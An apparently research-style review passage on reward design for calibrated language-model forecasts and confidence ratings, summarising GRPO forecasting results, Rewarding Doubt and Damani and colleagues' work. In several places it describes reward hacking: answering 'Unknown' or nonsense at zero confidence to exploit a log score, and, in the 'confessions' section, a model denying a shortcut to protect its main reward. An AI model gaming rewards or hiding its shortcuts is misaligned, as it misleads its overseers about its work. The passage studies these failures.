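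Extreme forecasts did appear with standard GRPO. Of the test forecasts, 39.3% were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. On a question about whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press conference, the model's reasoning described the probability as "almost zero", and its final answer was 0.000. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. In a larger run, with 100,000 additional generated questions and penalties for faulty text, the share was 13.1%.

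These percentages measure overconfidence only indirectly, since the right answer to some questions on a betting site is near 0 or 1. The accuracy figures are more informative. After training on the larger set, the version without the division had a Brier loss of 0.192, compared with 0.215 for the original model and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices. Its calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.054. However, removing the division without penalizing faulty text sometimes led the model to switch between English and Chinese or produce fragments of nonsense.

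Turtel and colleagues compared forecasts one at a time, so their results don't show whether the extreme answers to related questions were in the same direction, as they would be if the model were betting on a shared cause. The division is enough to explain the extreme answers.

### The same event at several dates

Ye and colleagues deliberately included questions with a shared outcome in their training set. They asked about each of 1,028 Polymarket events at several dates before it resolved, which produced 3,965 forecasting tasks. They scored every forecast about an event against its final outcome, but GRPO compared a forecast only with others made for the same event and date, so early forecasts weren't penalized for having less information than later ones.

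On 230 later events, the model trained on several dates per event had a lower loss than a comparison model trained on one date per event with the same number of sampled answers and updates.

| Model | Brier loss | Right outcome ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.731 | 41.6% |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% |
| Trained on several dates | 0.626 | 50.5% |
| Trained on several dates, with a notebook | 0.630 | 49.3% |

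The Brier loss here adds the squared differences between the forecast probability and the actual result for every possible outcome, so it can be as high as 2. The gain from training on several dates was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead (0.072) and smallest for those made in the last three days (0.017).

When a model is trained on forecasts of the same event from different dates, the outcome it learns from one can leak into another, just as the result of the election can reveal the results of the primaries. But if the model had mainly memorised outcomes, it should not have improved so much on events from the following spring. Repeating events seems to have helped more than it hurt, at least when the evidence changed from one date to the next.

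Ye and colleagues also tested forecasting separately from the search for evidence. They froze the articles that each model had found and gave them to several readers. The trained model scored about 0.06 better than the original when both read the same articles, and 0.035 better when neither had any articles. The second gain could come from better habits in stating probabilities, or from facts about recent events that the model had picked up from its training rewards. Using such facts would be legitimate in live forecasting, because the training events had already resolved.

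The notebook in the table's last row let the model carry notes from one date to the next. Each date's reward applied only to that date's forecast, so a step got no reward for writing notes that helped a later forecast. Ye and colleagues suggest this as a reason the notebook didn't help. Adding later rewards to earlier steps would give the model an incentive to write useful notes, but it would also make each earlier step's reward depend on several forecasts at once, a link that separate rewards avoid.

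### Keeping the rewards apart

Separate rewards can also keep the score for a model's confidence from influencing its answers. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a question and treated the answer as fixed. The model then rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the log score for that rating updated only the confidence step. A log score alone would normally reward nonsense answers given with zero confidence, but here it can't directly make a wrong answer more likely.

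The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered 63.1% of general-knowledge questions correctly before and after training, while its calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02. Accuracy changed by at most two percentage points in four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so the confidence training had little indirect effect on the answers.

Damani and colleagues made a similar comparison using the Brier score. They took a model already trained for correctness and then rewarded only its confidence. Accuracy fell to zero when the reward applied to the whole text, but stayed at 62.0% when it applied only to the passage in which the model assessed its answer and stated a confidence.

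This separate training was less effective than their combined reward. Right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones 53% of the time, compared with 69% under the combined reward. Chance would give 50%. Damani and colleagues suggest that training for correctness had left the model too uniform to learn well, or that the two rewards help each other when trained together. Bani-Harouni and colleagues reached 86% on their own questions with separate steps, so separate training can produce informative confidences.

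In OpenAI's December 2025 work on "confessions", a model gives an account of its own answer, and the grader scores this confession separately from the main answer. Without this separation, admitting a shortcut could lower the reward for the main answer, and the model would do better to deny it. Separate scores are not quite enough, because if the confession's score is also used to train the main answer, training may favour answers that are easy to describe accurately, just as a confidence score can favour answers that are certain to be wrong. To rule this out, the developer has to control which part of the text each score is used to train.

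Separate rewards can make related answers more consistent, though they don't force them to agree. Damani and colleagues sampled many answers to the same question and added up the model's average confidence in each distinct answer. Since only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. On HotpotQA, the totals for the model trained with the combined reward clustered around 1. On unfamiliar kinds of question, they were often higher, but still closer to 1 than those for the model trained on correctness alone. As with the forecasting models described earlier, the consistency seems to have come from better individual answers.

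### Several answers in one exercise

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a model on questions that have several right answers, such as a list of films by one director. The model gave a separate confidence for each item on its list. Training reduced its calibration error from 0.53 to 0.08 and hardly changed the share of correct items (25.5% before and 24.8% after). A model trained only on single answers also improved on lists, with an error of 0.18.

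This exercise scores many answers but leaves the model little room for strategy. The model writes its list before the confidence step, and the reward doesn't train how it writes the list, so it can't learn from the confidence scores to leave out difficult items or add easy ones. Each confidence is also scored separately with a proper scoring rule, so misreporting confidence on one item can't make up for a loss on another.

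None of these experiments directly tests whether a language model learns a strategy across different questions. Such a test would have the model answer several questions in one episode, give it a single reward for the set, and compare a plain sum with a reward that should in theory cause hedging or gambling. Hudson's simulations of forecasts that guide a decision come closer, because a model could gain reward by influencing which forecast counts, but they used small networks in an artificial world. In the clearest cases of exploitation in language models, the model gives an answer with a confidence, and it can exploit the reward just by writing "Unknown" and stating a confidence of 0.
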